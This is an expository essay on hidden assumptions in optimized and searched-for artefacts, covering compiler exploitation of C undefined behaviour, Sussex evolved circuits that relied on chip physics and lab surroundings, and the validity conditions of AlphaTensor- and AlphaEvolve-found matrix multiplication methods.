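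The multiplication is undefined even though every variable in the function is unsigned and unsigned overflow is defined. C widens small integer types to `int` before it multiplies them, and on this machine `int` is a signed 32-bit type with a maximum of 2,147,483,647, which the product exceeds. GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* describes this problem and adds that the misbehaviour "can even precede the overflow".

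The number is wrong because gcc assumes that the signed product doesn't overflow. Both factors lie between 0 and 65,535, so without overflow the product can't be negative. A number that isn't negative has the same signed and unsigned readings, so gcc drops the conversion to the unsigned variable `c` as superfluous and widens the signed product directly to 64 bits. This copies the product's top bit into all the new positions. The processor computes the correct 32 bits for 3,600,000,000, but their top bit is 1, so the upper half of the result fills with ones. The answer is too large by 2^64 − 2^32.

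When both factors are equal, the function is correct up to 46,340, so tests with small numbers will pass. But about 15% of all possible input pairs have a product above the limit. Ten random pairs would therefore expose the fault about four times in five, provided the tester compiles with optimization on and compares all 64 bits. In the TUN driver, well-chosen inputs could not have exposed the problem by themselves, because the missing check mattered only when memory was mapped at address zero.

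Programmers keep running into this rule. In 2016 a gcc user with a related problem asked how 65,535 multiplied by itself could be undefined. Pinski (2016) replied on gcc's bug tracker, in *Signed comparison instruction emitted for unsigned variable comparison*, "Because signed integer overflow is undefined". Eight years later another user brought an almost identical function to gcc's help list. One participant replied that gcc was not wrong, but Liu (2024), in *optimizer discards sign information*, called the behaviour "a real bug".

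### STACK: comparing the program with and without the assumption

Soon after the TUN disclosure, Sabin (2009), in *Linux 2.6.30+/SELinux/RHEL5 test kernel 0day, exploiting the unexploitable*, asked why gcc had no option to warn when it drops a null-pointer check. One difficulty is that compilers delete unneeded code all the time, nearly always harmlessly, and warning about every deletion would bury the few warnings that matter. Wang and colleagues built a checker, STACK, that separates harmful deletions from harmless ones by looking for code that a compiler can remove only by assuming that undefined behaviour never occurs. They call such code *unstable*.

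For a piece of code e and an input x, let R_e(x) be true if the program reaches e, and U_e(x) true if e executes undefined behaviour. The compiler's assumption about the whole program is then

$$\Delta(x) = \bigwedge_{e} \left( R_e(x) \Rightarrow \neg U_e(x) \right)$$

STACK first uses a solver to look for any input that reaches e, without assuming Δ. If there is none, e is ordinary dead code and STACK ignores it. Otherwise, STACK looks for an input that satisfies both R_e(x) and Δ(x). If none exists, e is removable only because of the assumption, and STACK reports it. In the TUN function, the program reaches the `return` only if `tun` is null, but Δ requires that `tun` is not null. The solver therefore finds an input that reaches the `return` but none that also satisfies Δ, so STACK reports it.

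A second pair of questions covers expressions that a compiler can simplify. For example, STACK tests whether the overflow check `x + 100 < x`, for a signed 32-bit x, can be replaced with "false" by searching for an input on which the two differ. Without the assumption Δ, arithmetic wraps around, and x = 2,147,483,600 is such an input because the sum becomes −2,147,483,596. Δ rules out every input that overflows, so under Δ the check is always false, and STACK warns that it is unstable.

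To find the assumption behind a deletion, STACK removes the conditions from the second query one at a time and reruns the solver each time. If the solver now finds an input, the deletion depended on the removed condition. STACK's warning lists each such condition, for example "pointer overflow", along with the line and the possible replacement.

Answering these questions for a whole program is infeasible, so STACK examines one function at a time and uses only conditions from operations that must run before e. It can therefore miss unstable code, but a compiler is allowed to remove any code STACK reports. STACK analyzed the 14,136 files of the Linux kernel in 62 minutes on a six-core machine. It found seven of ten known examples from real systems. It also misses the multiplication above, because it works on LLVM's internal form of the program, where the sign conversion isn't an instruction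 and so there is nothing to delete. Wang tried an extension that caught this case, but it raised too many false alarms.

### What STACK found

Between July 2012 and March 2013, Wang and colleagues ran STACK on widely used systems software and sent patches to the developers, who confirmed and fixed 161 new bugs. In a breakdown of 160 of them, 32 were in the Linux kernel, 21 in the video libraries FFmpeg and Libav, 11 in the authentication system Kerberos, 9 in the database Postgres and 5 in Python. Null pointers accounted for 44, pointer overflow for 29, and signed overflow and oversized shifts for 23 each.

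Some of these bugs caused trouble even without optimization. Postgres had to guard against dividing −2^63 by −1, because the result, 2^63, is one more than the largest signed 64-bit integer. Its code did the division first and then checked the quotient for overflow. On 64-bit x86 processors the division instruction itself raises an exception, so anyone who could submit a query containing this division could crash the server. The Postgres developers had tried the division in 2006 and decided that it "seemed OK". Wang and colleagues think they had tested on 32-bit x86, where the compiler calls a library function that returns −2^63 without raising an exception.

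The developers then wrote a new check, which negates the number and tests whether its sign changes. Negating −2^63 is undefined too, so a compiler may delete this check as well. Wang and colleagues call such code a *time bomb* because none of the compilers they tried deleted the check, but a later one might.

Each of 12 tested C and C++ compilers discarded at least one of a handful of typical safety checks. Wang's lecture shows how successive versions of gcc handled five of these checks. The 1992 version kept them all, the 2001 version discarded one, and the count rose to two in 2006, three in 2007 and four in 2014. Upgrading the compiler can therefore break code that has passed its tests for years, even if the source hasn't changed.

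To measure how precise the warnings are, Wang and colleagues went through every one for two programs. The Kerberos developers fixed all 11 of theirs. Postgres had 68:

| Postgres warnings | Number |
|---|---|
| Developers fixed the bug after seeing the server crash | 9 |
| Intel's or PathScale's compiler already deleted the check | 29 |
| Time bombs | 26 |
| Redundant code that a compiler may safely delete | 4 |

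The analysis counts only the last four of the 68 warnings as false, a rate of 6%. That count is generous, since the Postgres developers had fixed only 9 and were still discussing 29. The low rate still shows that STACK's warnings describe real dependence on the assumption.

Wang and colleagues also ran STACK on the Debian Linux distribution. It checked 8,575 packages with C or C++ code and issued at least one warning for 3,471 of them (40%). It issued about 72,000 warnings in all, over four fifths of which involved null pointers.

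The 40% counts every package with at least one warning, however large the package, so it doesn't measure how many packages fail in use. Nobody sorted the Debian warnings by hand, unlike those for Postgres. Some will concern time bombs that no current compiler deletes. Others will concern dangerous inputs that can't occur, which STACK can't rule out because it doesn't look at what a function's callers guarantee. For example, it flagged a null-pointer check in the Linux kernel although the calling code ensures that the pointer is never null. In terms of the sets defined at the start, a warning establishes that a compiler is allowed to shrink *E*, the conditions under which the compiled program does what its author intended. It doesn't establish that the compiler actually does so, or that *U* contains any of the lost conditions.

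### How much speed the assumption buys

The usual defence of these optimizations is speed, and single loops can gain a lot. Popescu and Lopes give the example of a loop that fills an array:

`for (int i = 0; i <= n; ++i) a[i] = 42;`

On a 64-bit processor, addresses have 64 bits but `i` has 32, so the program would have to widen `i` in every iteration. The compiler avoids this by keeping `i` in 64 bits from the start, which speeds up the loop by up to 40% on some processors. If `n` is 2,147,483,647, a 32-bit `i` would wrap around and never exceed `n`, so the original loop would never end, while the 64-bit version would. Because signed overflow is undefined, the compiler may ignore that case.

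To find out how much whole programs gain when a compiler exploits undefined behaviour, Popescu and Lopes identified 18 ways in which LLVM does so. LLVM already had switches to turn off six of these, and they added switches for the other 12. They used Alive2, a verifier for LLVM's optimizations, to look for cases they had missed. Then they compiled 24 programs totalling 7.3 million lines of code, including a video encoder, the SQLite database and LLVM itself, and ran 129 performance tests on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. They treated differences of up to 2% as noise.

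Exploiting undefined behaviour brought minimal gains overall. Intel and AMD processors ran most of the extra instructions without slowing down. Without the assumptions, the ARM machine was somewhat slower on average when the compiler handled each source file separately, but faster on average with *link-time optimization*, which lets the compiler analyze all the files together. Turning off all 18 assumptions at once gave the worst results.

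Popescu and Lopes then traced 12 of the notable changes to their causes. The table gives six of them.

| Program | What the compiler could no longer assume | Change in speed | Can LLVM recover the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| simdjson | A C++ object starts at a suitably aligned address | −13% | Yes, with link-time optimization |
| espeak | Pointers into different arrays never meet | −4.2% | Yes, with moderate work |
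| simdjson | Conditions that the programmer declared always true | −4% | No |
| pbzip2 | Programs never read through null pointers | −3.2% | Yes, with moderate work |
| sqlite | Data in memory is suitably aligned | −3% | No |
| jpegxl | Division never overflows or has a zero divisor | +7% | No loss |

The image codec jpegxl sped up only because the added checks happened to move a frequently run loop to an address that suited the processor. Such effects make small speedups and slowdowns hard to interpret.

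Of the 12 changes, only the two marked "No" cause losses that standard compiler techniques can't recover. The null-pointer assumption caused the vulnerability in the TUN driver, and switching it off reduced pbzip2's performance by 3.2%. The loss was that large because LLVM's analysis doesn't infer that a pointer the program has just used successfully is safe to use again.

As its authors acknowledge, the study may have missed some uses of undefined behaviour, and compilers may be better tuned for some programs than for others. Scientific computing may have more to gain, since earlier work cited in the study puts the upper bound there at 20% if the compiler had perfect information of this kind. In several cases, "recoverable" also means that someone would first have to improve LLVM.

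### Who is responsible

Compiler developers hold that a program with undefined behaviour has broken its contract with the compiler. When gcc began to delete the check `x + 100 < x`, a user demanded a fix, saying the change would create major security problems everywhere. A gcc developer replied, "I am sorry that you wrote broken code to begin with". The TUN flaw led to the same dispute. One user insisted that it was a compiler bug whatever the "language lawyer" developers said, and Eager (2009), a compiler developer, replied in *Linux "NULL pointer dereferece" in the News* that the user had misunderstood how compilers analyse code. In 2008 the US security centre US-CERT advised programmers to avoid newer versions of gcc because they removed pointer checks. The gcc developers objected that the standard allows this and that other compilers do it too, and US-CERT changed "gcc" to "some C compilers".

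They are right about the wording of the standard, and Wang and colleagues agree that these deletions are not compiler bugs. The critics' better argument is that hardly any programmers manage to avoid undefined behaviour. Unix code tested for signed overflow with `mpid + 1 < 0` before C had a standard. Regehr guesses in *It's Time to Get Serious About Exploiting Undefined Behavior* that most or all runs of gcc and LLVM are undefined under the 1989 standard. Popescu and Lopes found undefined behaviour in their benchmarks, including a password cracker that read an uninitialised variable.

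Compiler developers have sometimes chosen not to exploit undefined behaviour because doing so broke programs in practice, even though the programs were at fault. In C++, for example, a variable of an *enum* type should hold only values from a limited range, but many programs combine these values in ways that produce results outside it. Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, therefore doesn't exploit this rule unless the user asks it to.

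Wang and colleagues want programmers to avoid undefined behaviour, but they also think compilers should keep a check that the programmer plainly intended. Many processors set a flag when an addition overflows, so a compiler could turn `x + 100 < x` into a fast test of that flag. The standard permits this just as it permits deleting the check. Measurements by Popescu and Lopes strengthen this position. Deleting such checks might be worth the security risk if it made whole programs much faster, but it made little difference to the speed of most programs they tested.

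### Withdrawing the assumption or checking it

Some compiler options turn off this assumption for one kind of undefined behaviour. With `-fwrapv`, gcc lets signed integers wrap around, and multiplying 60,000 by 60,000 gives the right result. `-fno-strict-overflow` did not help when Wang tried it on gcc 4.7 and 4.8. The option missing from the vulnerable kernels, `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, keeps the check in the TUN driver but leaves the faulty read where it was, so a null pointer can still crash the process. When Wang and colleagues wrote, gcc had no such option for shifts or division, and other compilers did not always support gcc's options or interpret them the same way.

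The Postgres developers tried compiling with less optimization instead. This is unreliable because some compilers discard checks even at optimization level zero, which should turn optimization off. In 2006 a programmer reported that gcc had deleted a check on network packets at that level.

Changing the source is safer. In the multiplication, converting both factors to unsigned 32-bit numbers first is enough. GNU's *Integer Type Overflow* describes ready-made macros that test for overflow without causing it, and warns that a compiler may treat a handwritten test as false.

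*Sanitizers* check the assumption while the program runs. The option `-fsanitize=undefined` adds code that detects and reports many kinds of undefined behaviour. When a program multiplies 65,535 by 65,535, it prints that the product "cannot be represented in type 'int'". The option would also have caught the misplaced read in the TUN driver if a test had passed it a null pointer. But a sanitizer can only report undefined behaviour that the inputs trigger, and many such tools slow programs down too much for everyday use.

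Tools that generate test inputs automatically can miss these faults for another reason. KLEE, one such tool, executes programs symbolically and treats signed addition as wrapping around. In its analysis, the check `x + 100 < x` catches large values of x, even though gcc has removed that check from the program people will run. Compiler optimizations can also delete a sanitizer's own checks, so that a program can execute undefined behaviour during a test and produce no report. *Don't Look UB* (Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2023) examines these optimizations.

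## Evolved circuits that depend on one chip, one temperature or one room

A programmer can look up a C compiler's assumptions in the written language standard, but no document lists everything a chip does. A data sheet specifies how a chip will behave if the designer follows certain rules. A search that ignores those rules can produce circuits that depend on behavior the data sheet doesn't cover. Researchers at the University of Sussex deliberately ran such searches in the 1990s. The resulting circuits are probably the best-known examples of hidden assumptions, and popular accounts often get the details wrong.

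### A tone discriminator without a clock

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216 field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that can be rewired by loading new bits into its configuration memory. The chip has 64×64 cells. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours, and it can compute any logical function of two inputs and also pass a neighbour's signal straight through. Thompson used a 10×10 corner, where 1,800 bits (18 per cell) determine what every cell computes and where its signals go. No setting of these bits can damage the chip, so the search could try any setting.

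The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor to time the input, but Thompson's circuits had neither. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to get through a cell, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts 200,000 times as long, so many people thought that 100 cells could not tell the tones apart.

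The search was a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds each generation from the better members of the last. Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. The best string of each generation survived unchanged, and the other 49 places went to offspring, which often combined parts of two parents and had 2.7 flipped bits on average. To score a string, the computer loaded it into the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If i_t is its reading for burst t, the score is proportional to

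$$\left|\,k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

where S₁ contains the five slow bursts and S₁₀ the five fast ones. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal, and their small difference closes a loophole. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output ought to score zero, but slight frequency effects in the integrator gave such circuits a little credit, and the search could not get past them. Thompson adjusted the constants until copying earned nothing.

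In the first generation, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one copied its input, and after 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, though rare unwanted spikes remained until around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks, mostly because each candidate needed five seconds of testing.

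Some of the waveforms produced during evolution would have looked absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small group of transistors with very high amplification, and it behaves like logic only if its output has time to settle fully high or fully low. The score did not reward circuits for letting outputs settle. The final circuit is full of feedback loops that run without a clock, which the usual design rules forbid.

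### Finding the cells that matter

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path through wires and cells that could lead to the output. This eliminated about half the circuit. The second method was *clamping*, which means fixing a cell's computed output at a constant 0 or 1. A program repeated three steps:

1. Pick a cell at random and clamp it to a random value.
2. Measure the score, with a longer test than the one used during evolution.
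3. Undo the clamp if the score has dropped, and otherwise leave it in place.

The program keeps clamping cells until only the necessary ones are left unclamped. Some cells in the top-left corner had so little influence that the test missed the loss from clamping any one of them, but by the time the program had clamped them all, the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson therefore tested these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp.

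Several of the 32 remaining cells had no wired path to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Clamping those in the top-left corner had a small effect, either some stray pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Clamping one cell at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit's operation, even though no neighbour received that cell's computed value. Two signals that the circuit does use pass through the same cell. Thompson suggested that such cells affect their immediate neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

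Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), a popular retelling, says that there were five disconnected cells and that disabling any one of them destroyed the chip's ability to tell the tones apart. This is roughly right for the bottom-right cell but exaggerated for the others. The article also gives the number of working cells as 37, while Thompson counted 32.

How the circuit measures time is still not fully understood. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that, after months of analysis, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell called its workings "bizarre" and could not fully explain them. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell suspect parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and transistors to store a little charge, which could change the delays inside the circuit according to the input frequency. Thompson and Layzell also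 simulated the circuit and built a copy from separate small chips, but neither version worked.

Clamping is useful here because it showed that the circuit depended on unconnected cells before anyone knew why, and it didn't require a list of suspected causes. But it can only reveal dependence on things the experimenter can switch off one at a time, and temperature can't be switched off.

### Temperature and position

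Thompson did not control the laboratory's temperature during evolution, so the temperature of the chip's case varied by about 5 °C either side of roughly 31 °C. The final circuit worked perfectly over that 10-degree range. Thompson tested it hotter by putting a 60-watt light bulb next to the chip, and colder by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

At 43.0 °C the output for the fast tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C the output for the slow tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 31.2 °C the output was steadily high for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for every frequency below 1.6 kHz, which left a good margin around the test tones of about 10.4 and 1.04 kHz. Twelve degrees of warming more than doubled the upper limit, from 4.5 kHz to beyond 10.4 kHz. The circuit has no time reference except the speed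 of its own components, which changes with temperature.

*T*, the conditions that the evaluator covers, included a 10-degree range because the room's temperature varied over the weeks. Nobody planned this, but it probably helped make the circuit tolerant of temperature changes. In an air-conditioned room, the same search might have produced a more temperature-sensitive circuit with the same perfect score.

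The circuit's position on the chip did not vary, and Thompson expected trouble if it changed, since nominally identical cells differ slightly in their delays and capacitances. To test this, he loaded the final population into a different 10×10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there. After 100 more generations, the search had restored perfect performance. At five seconds per candidate, this took about seven hours, compared with more than two weeks for the original run. When Thompson moved the new population back to the old region, the best circuit again lost some of its score, and another worked perfectly.

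Retellings tend to describe the dependence as absolute. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, says that the circuit worked "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab" and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one chip. Thompson's measurements support a dependence on both, but performance fell gradually and more evolution could quickly restore it. Gordon and Bentley describe the design as not portable to another chip or to another area of the same chip. That is fair from an engineer's point of view, because a component whose output has to be steady is no use at 93%. However, the population already contained a nearly perfect circuit for the new region, though nobody could have identified it without testing the population there.

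### Oscillators that used the laboratory

Layzell's experiments went a level lower, from logic cells to single transistors. Layzell built an "evolvable motherboard", a grid of electronic switches that can connect plug-in components in any combination. With ten transistors and no capacitors, the search had to find an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25 kHz. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, and a score based on oscillation alone would have been zero for practically every candidate. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if the signal was only noise. Bird and Layzell give the score as

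$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - \left|f_{\text{target}} - f\right|\right)$$

Here a is the amplitude and f the frequency, both averaged over 20 samples, and k is a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies among the samples, so it rewards a steady frequency. If f was 60 Hz or lower, a candidate's score was just its amplitude, a, because British mains electricity hums at 50 Hz and Layzell did not want to mistake that hum for the circuit's own oscillation.

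Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, with a frequency within 1% of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The 20 samples covered only 2 milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. Layzell had shut out mains hum, the one outside signal an electronics engineer would expect, but not the radio signals.

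A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms provided the input. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and stayed high until the person moved away or touched something earthed. This supports the explanation, because only an input with very high resistance would respond like that.

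When Layzell replaced the transistors in the successful oscillators with others of the same type, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, although the search had brought it to within 1% of the target. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance Layzell expected to find in the circuit did not oscillate.

In earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope. They had relied on its input as a path to ground with a resistance of 10 million ohms. Layzell confirmed this by simulating a circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked. Measurements with the same oscilloscope could not have revealed this dependence, because connecting it provided the path to ground.

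Some oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. When Layzell reloaded the circuit, it worked with the iron on or off, but it failed if the computer set the switches in a different order during loading. Bird and Layzell conclude that the circuit relied on some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only one switching sequence produced. A tiny disturbance in the power supply was apparently enough to destroy that condition. The hidden assumption was therefore about how the circuit had been started, although the usual summary is that it needed a soldering iron to be plugged in.

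### The experiments on modern chips

Xilinx discontinued its XC6200 chips soon after Thompson's experiments, and manufacturers stopped publishing what the configuration bits of their FPGAs do. This kind of research on FPGAs largely stopped until outsiders worked out the configuration format of a cheap chip, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used that chip to repeat one of Thompson's earlier experiments, the evolution of an oscillator, and were still working on the tone discriminator at the time.

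They first measured how much the chips differ. They designed an oscillator by hand and loaded it into four chips of the same model. The oscillator passes a signal through all 96 blocks of the chip's central column in turn. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%.

Their evolved oscillator was much less tolerant of a change of chip. On two of three other chips it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the one it had evolved to produce. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. At 7 °C, in a refrigerator, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed to nearly its usual temperature. In both cases normal behaviour then returned.

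This dependence seems far stronger than the one Thompson measured, but the two are hard to compare. Thompson moved a circuit within one chip and reported the loss as a share of the score, while Whitley and colleagues moved theirs between chips and reported the output itself. Their oscillator was also unreliable on its original chip. The evaluator counted how often the voltage rose past 2 volts in one second, and the circuit met the target with a high voltage that dipped at irregular intervals. When they measured it again, the count could be off by as much as 100 a second. Because a circuit can get full marks from such an evaluator without a regular rhythm, some of the trouble on other chips may have arisen because the circuit was never a proper oscillator.

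### Evolving for a range of conditions

Ordinary digital design avoids these problems by following rules. A manufacturer guarantees that each cell will act as a perfect logic gate as long as the temperature and supply voltage stay within stated limits and signals have enough time to settle. A circuit that follows the rules has stated operating conditions, and under those conditions it works on every chip of that type. A search can follow the same rules. Gordon and Bentley describe work at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory in which researchers evolved circuits in a simulator because the intended chip wore out after about 10,000 reprogrammings. They allowed no feedback loops. Without such loops, a circuit's final output doesn't depend on the speed of its gates, so it is the same in the simulator and on the chip.

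The drawback is that the search cannot find circuits like the tone discriminator, which Thompson believed took up much less silicon than a human design would. Thompson wanted to keep such circuits within reach and test candidates under more varied conditions instead. The original paper proposes scoring every candidate on about ten chips at once, taken from different production batches and kept at different temperatures by heat pumps. Because the chips would run in parallel, the search would take no longer.

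*On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) sets out an *operational envelope*, a list of the conditions under which the circuit has to work. According to Gordon and Bentley, the list covered temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. Thompson then continued evolving the final population of the tone experiment on five chips held at the limits of the envelope. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases, but Gordon and Bentley do not say how much. They also point out that nothing guaranteed correct behaviour at every point within the envelope.

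Testing at the limits makes sense if behaviour changes smoothly between them. Heating and cooling moved the tone discriminator's frequency response in opposite directions, so a circuit that works at both extremes of temperature will probably work in between. The argument is weaker with seven conditions, because five chips can represent only a few of the possible combinations. The list of conditions can also be incomplete. Thompson's included electronic surroundings, which would cover a radio signal, but not the order in which the computer sets the switches.

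Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, kept the operating envelope and gave the circuit a 6 MHz clock, which the search could use or ignore. The evolved circuit used it. According to Gordon and Bentley, when they ran the design in a digital simulator, which models perfect logic gates and none of the chip's other physics, it behaved exactly like the real circuit. This is much better evidence of robustness than success on a few more chips, because it means the circuit needs only what the manufacturer guarantees for every chip of the type. The simulation also showed many transient signals, which a human designer would normally avoid. Thompson interpreted this to mean that evolution can find circuits that obey the digital rules but that people would not think of.

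It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the envelope, because the clock was also new. A clock solves the timing problem directly, since its frequency doesn't depend on the temperature of the cells. A run with the clock on a single chip at a single temperature would have separated the two effects.

A simulator can introduce assumptions too. John Koza's group evolved many analogue circuits in the simulator SPICE but could not build some of them, because SPICE permits currents far higher than real components can carry. SPICE also ran every test at exactly 27 °C. Adrian Stoica's group, by contrast, had transistor networks that worked in hardware but sometimes failed in simulation. The group therefore tested some members of each generation on the chip and the others in the simulator, so that circuits that depend on the peculiarities of either tend to be eliminated over time.

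### Multipliers from part of a truth table

The conditions in Thompson's envelope are physical. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson similarly asked whether a search that tests circuits on only some inputs will find one that is correct for all of them. They searched for a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. Its *truth table*, the list of all inputs with the correct outputs, has 64 rows, each with a six-bit product.

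Gordon and Bentley report that evolution on a fixed subset of the 64 rows never produced a circuit that was correct on all of them. Drawing a new random subset in every generation did not help either. They take this as a sign that the search had little memory. A circuit only has to do well on the current rows, and its descendants may lose that ability as soon as the rows change.

If the evaluator leaves out four rows, the circuit can give any of 64 outputs on each of them without losing a point, so 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, different functions get a perfect score. Only one of them is multiplication. The search will find it only if correct circuits are easier to reach than the others, and in these experiments they apparently weren't.

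This probably explains why the same approach worked better for temperature. A circuit's behaviour at 30 °C is a good guide to its behaviour at 31 °C, whereas a logic circuit can compute 5 × 6 correctly and still get 5 × 7 wrong. Thompson's plan also scored each candidate under all the chosen conditions every time, so a gain on one chip could not hide a loss on another. Miller and Thomson had more success with square roots, where some acceptable circuits evolved from an incomplete table. The missing rows mainly tested the low-order bits of the result, where an error changes the number only slightly. The circuits were good approximations, which is enough for some uses but not for a multiplier.

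A table with 64 rows can be tested in full, but this soon becomes impossible as inputs are added. A circuit with 80 inputs has 2⁸⁰ rows, and testing each one once at a million tests a second would take about 38 billion years. The alternative is to test a small set of rows that is sure to expose any error. Imamura, Foster and Krings (2000), in *The test vector problem and limitations to evolving digital circuits*, argue that there is no efficient way to choose such a set, because chip manufacturers face the same problem when they test for defects and have not solved it. According to Gordon and Bentley, the three think that partial tables may still be sufficient where many inputs don't matter, as in some kinds of pattern recognition. Partial tables are poorly suited to multiplication because every row is equally important.

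Testing evolved logic on every possible input can still miss a dependence on the system that runs it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Babak Hodjat used a system called EC-Star to evolve rules for a multiplexer, a device that passes on one of several input signals. There seemed to be too few rules to do the job, so the experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring and tested the rules on every possible case. The rules passed every test, but they worked only with the order in which EC-Star's logic engine happened to evaluate them, which never changed between tests. The same rules could fail in an engine that used a different order.

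### What so few circuits can establish

These experiments are too small to give precise success rates. If the five cases in Thompson's envelope experiment were independent trials, four successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere between 28% and 99%. Layzell's 10 successes in 20 runs allow a range from 27% to 73%. Whitley and colleagues' oscillator failed on all three of the other chips, but up to 71% of such chips might still run it properly. That last figure applies to only one circuit, so estimating how often evolved circuits in general survive a move to another chip would take many circuits from separate runs.

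These circuits aren't a typical sample either. The Sussex researchers removed the clock and the other safeguards of conventional design to see what would happen, and people retell the strangest results most often. The circuits therefore don't show how common hidden assumptions are in searches that keep to the digital rules.

The evidence is much stronger for individual circuits, because the experimenters intervened instead of only observing. Unplugging the oscilloscope stopped the circuit, and a resistor took the oscilloscope's place in the simulation. Clamping a cell with no wired path to the output made the tone discriminator perform worse. One such result proves that a circuit depends on something outside its diagram. But the experimenters could not count all of a circuit's dependencies, since several were found by accident. Layzell learned about the starting condition because someone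 disconnected a soldering iron while the circuit was running.

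## Algorithms, heuristics and binaries found by search

The evolved circuits depended on physical conditions that nobody had written down. For an algorithm found by search, the condition can instead be a short mathematical statement that comes with a proof. But some software found by search works well only on data like that used in the search, and only later studies identified which features mattered.

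### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with fewer multiplications

The textbook method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 64 multiplications of entries. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it recursively to 4×4 matrices takes 49. The count matters because the entries can be large blocks of a bigger matrix, and multiplying two blocks takes far longer than adding them.

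Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searched for better methods. If a, b and c stand for the entries of the two matrices and their product, every method it considers computes R products and adds them up with certain weights:

$$m_r = \Big(\sum_i u^{(r)}_i a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i v^{(r)}_i b_i\Big), \qquad c_i = \sum_{r=1}^{R} w^{(r)}_i m_r$$

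The search chooses the weights u, v and w. It starts with a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones that represents matrix multiplication, and subtracts the contribution of each product it chooses. Once only zeros remain, the formulas are an algebraic identity and hold for all matrices. The evaluator therefore proves them correct without using test matrices.

AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. A term that appears twice in a sum cancels there, which makes unwanted terms easier to remove, but in ordinary arithmetic it stays. If someone ran the method on ordinary integers, each entry of the result could be off by any even number, so only its last binary digit would be reliable. Fawzi and colleagues state the condition together with the result. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor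 found thousands of new methods for 4×4 matrices, but none with fewer than 49 multiplications.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, using complex weights. The method also gives correct results for real matrices, but its intermediate values are still complex. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so the method saves nothing for a single pair of real 4×4 matrices.

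Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the need for complex numbers within weeks. They used a symmetry of matrix multiplication. For invertible matrices U, V and W, one can replace A by U⁻¹AV and B by V⁻¹BW, multiply these, and recover AB from the result. Building such a replacement into a method changes its weights but not its number of multiplications, and they found one that makes all of AlphaEvolve's weights rational. Only the form in which the search found the method required complex numbers, so the stated precondition was narrower than necessary.

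| Method | Multiplications | Where it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen, two levels | 49 | any ring |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | arithmetic modulo 2 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues | 48 | any ring in which 2 has an inverse |

Even a proved condition can be misstated. The abstract by Dumas and colleagues gives the last condition correctly in one sentence, but in another it describes the method as valid over every ring (a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication) "except those of characteristic 2", meaning those where 1 + 1 = 0. That description is too broad. Unsigned 32-bit integers, which wrap around at 2³², form a ring where 1 + 1 is not 0, but no such integer times 2 gives 1. A programmer who relied on the looser sentence would have no value to use for the weight ½.

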